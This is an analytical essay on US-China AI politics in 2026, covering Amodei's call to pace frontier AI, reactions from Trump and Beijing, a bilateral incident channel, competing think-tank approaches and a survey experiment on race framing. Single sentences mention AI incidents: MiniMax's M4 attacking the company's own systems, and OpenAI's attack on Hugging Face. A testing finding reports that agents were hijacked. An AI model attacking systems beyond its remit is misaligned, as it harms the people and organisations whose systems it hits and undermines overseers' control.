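In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting, and that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he urged the US government to keep China from buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and called for action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

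Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the essay, according to ChinaTechNews' *Politicians to Humanity* (2026), but Trump did not. Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that he told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. On Monday 14 September, he attacked Amodei on Truth Social. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI and said the United States must keep its lead over China. He thought the campaign for a slowdown benefited China, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

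Beijing replied the same Monday. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering" and objected to his call for continued chip restrictions. Stan attributes the criticism to the commerce ministry instead, so both ministries may have responded. Hsiao writes that Chinese state media called the proposal a strategy to contain China, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

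Trump and the Chinese state media each responded mainly to the part of the essay that would hurt their own side. Trump accused it of helping China, since a slower American industry could help China catch up. The state media accused it of containing China, since a ban on chip sales would hold China back. Beijing's reply therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a proposal for a joint slowdown without chip controls.

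American critics noticed the same tension. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and quoted him telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

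His position is consistent if chip controls preserve a lead that gives the United States room to slow down. But the controls also give China a reason to refuse the coordination that a longer slowdown requires. China would have to accept staying behind to join a slowdown that preserves the American lead.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

The two governments had begun talking about AI before the essay appeared. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) says they agreed to set up an official dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during trade talks in September. China's commerce ministry called these exchanges the first dialogue on the subject.

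Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for "SI incidents". It said the dialogue's next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese government used the term "AI" throughout its announcement and said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026".

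The different names probably matter little. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general because he dislikes the old one, while researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. If officials read the American wording in the researchers' sense, the channel would cover almost nothing that exists today.

Neither announcement included a commitment to slow AI development. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought people might remember it as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. But a hotline is meant to prevent dangerous misunderstandings, not to slow development. One government could use it to tell the other that an attack came from a runaway model and not from its armed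 forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in the post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese negotiators had left the details for November because time was short. The post suggested that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side doesn't comply. It also suggested giving more countries a voice. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could move first if Washington was slow.

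The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described similar aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to cover testing methods and a direct way to send alerts about serious incidents. The governments would share how they test advanced models before release, but they made no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

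A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a clear threshold, Beijing might see no reason to tell Washington about an incident like the recent one in which MiniMax's M4 attacked only the company's own systems. A government also can't send a prompt alert about an attack its own companies haven't noticed, as was the case in the first week of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

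Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement. An agreement would be a significant step, but one unconfirmed report is not enough to establish it.

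Xinhua didn't mention a session of the AI dialogue either. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month, so it is unclear whether officials met in time. The article's author, Gilad Abiri, welcomed the incident channel but pointed out that it helps only after something goes wrong. He wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

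Meanwhile, the rivalry over chips continued. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides were still divided over chips and export controls after the meeting. On the day Abiri's article appeared, Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted several companies in Southeast Asia, including one with links to Alibaba.

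### One test result, two accounts

The table shows how differently people use the same rivalry.

| Who | How the rivalry enters the argument | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | China would benefit if America slowed down | No slowdown and no global rules |
| Chinese officials and state media | Americans use safety to contain China | No chip curbs; cooperation to keep AI under human control |
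| Amodei | An authoritarian lead would be dangerous | Chip controls, a slower pace and talks with China |
| Remler | The Chinese state can use Chinese models against America | Faster and stricter American tests of those models |
| Sheehan | Rivals won't sign binding agreements, but accidents can cross borders | Exchanges on how to test models and make them safer |

Remler and Sheehan both work at Washington think tanks and take Chinese AI seriously. They differ most clearly over CAISI's 2025 finding that attackers could hijack DeepSeek-based agents 12 times as often as American ones.

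In the CNAS report, Remler lists this finding among threats to national security. He argues that the most significant risks come from the political system that builds Chinese models, and that Chinese security services are well placed to exploit the models' weaknesses. He recommends that the Commerce Department publish an assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. He also wants a classified programme that attacks Chinese models to find their flaws, and monthly meetings to share information with allies.

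Sheehan's approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", would treat the DeepSeek finding as a fault worth helping to fix, though he doesn't discuss the finding himself. Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, and the two would exchange information about new threats and ways to test for them. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary. American officials wouldn't have to trust Chinese promises, because they could tell from detailed technical conversations whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for safety, and would walk away if that was all China wanted.

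He also thinks Americans could learn from China's experience with registering and testing models, although he would not copy its speech controls. Remler, by contrast, describes China's AI governance as a tool of political control rather than safety in the Western sense.

CAISI's results support Sheehan on DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking. GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed after Remler's report, resisted all the public hijacking attacks. Its developer, Z.ai, works under the same party-state as DeepSeek, so the political system can't be the whole reason for DeepSeek's poor result. But Remler's other concerns don't depend on that weakness. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, however well their models resist hijacking.

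The two approaches could therefore lead to opposite judgements of a safer Chinese model. Sheehan would welcome it, because an AI accident in China could also hurt Americans. Remler would have one fewer vulnerability to worry about, but foreign businesses might then adopt the model more widely, and he considers dependence on Chinese AI a threat in itself. An American official who wants Chinese models to be safe would ask for many of the same tests as one who wants nobody to use them, but only the first would want to share the results with DeepSeek.

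### Does race framing change people's minds?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, tested messages about an AI arms race with China on about 2,000 American adults in 2018. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three messages: one that was nationalist, one that stressed the risk of war and one that appealed to common humanity. Respondents then rated how much they agreed with each of two statements, that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

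The messages did little to change people's views. Respondents' support for investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation, so they didn't treat the two as alternatives. This weakens the case of politicians who present competition and cooperation as a choice.

The experiment could have missed modest effects. With about 500 people in each group and support near 50%, researchers can reliably detect a change of about nine percentage points, but not one of three or four, which could still decide a close vote. Reliably detecting a five-point change would take roughly 1,600 people in each group.

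The questions also concerned military AI and were asked years before most people had used a chatbot, so they don't show how Americans would respond today to the claim that regulating Anthropic helps China. A new experiment could test that by describing the same safety law to everyone and telling only half of them that Chinese companies would not have to follow it. Researchers could also run a matching version in China, and could add a group that is told both countries have agreed to the same rule. If support for the law fell among people told that the other country's companies were exempt, but not among those told of the agreement, the main obstacle would be fear of acting alone. If support was low in both groups, people would probably have other objections to the law.
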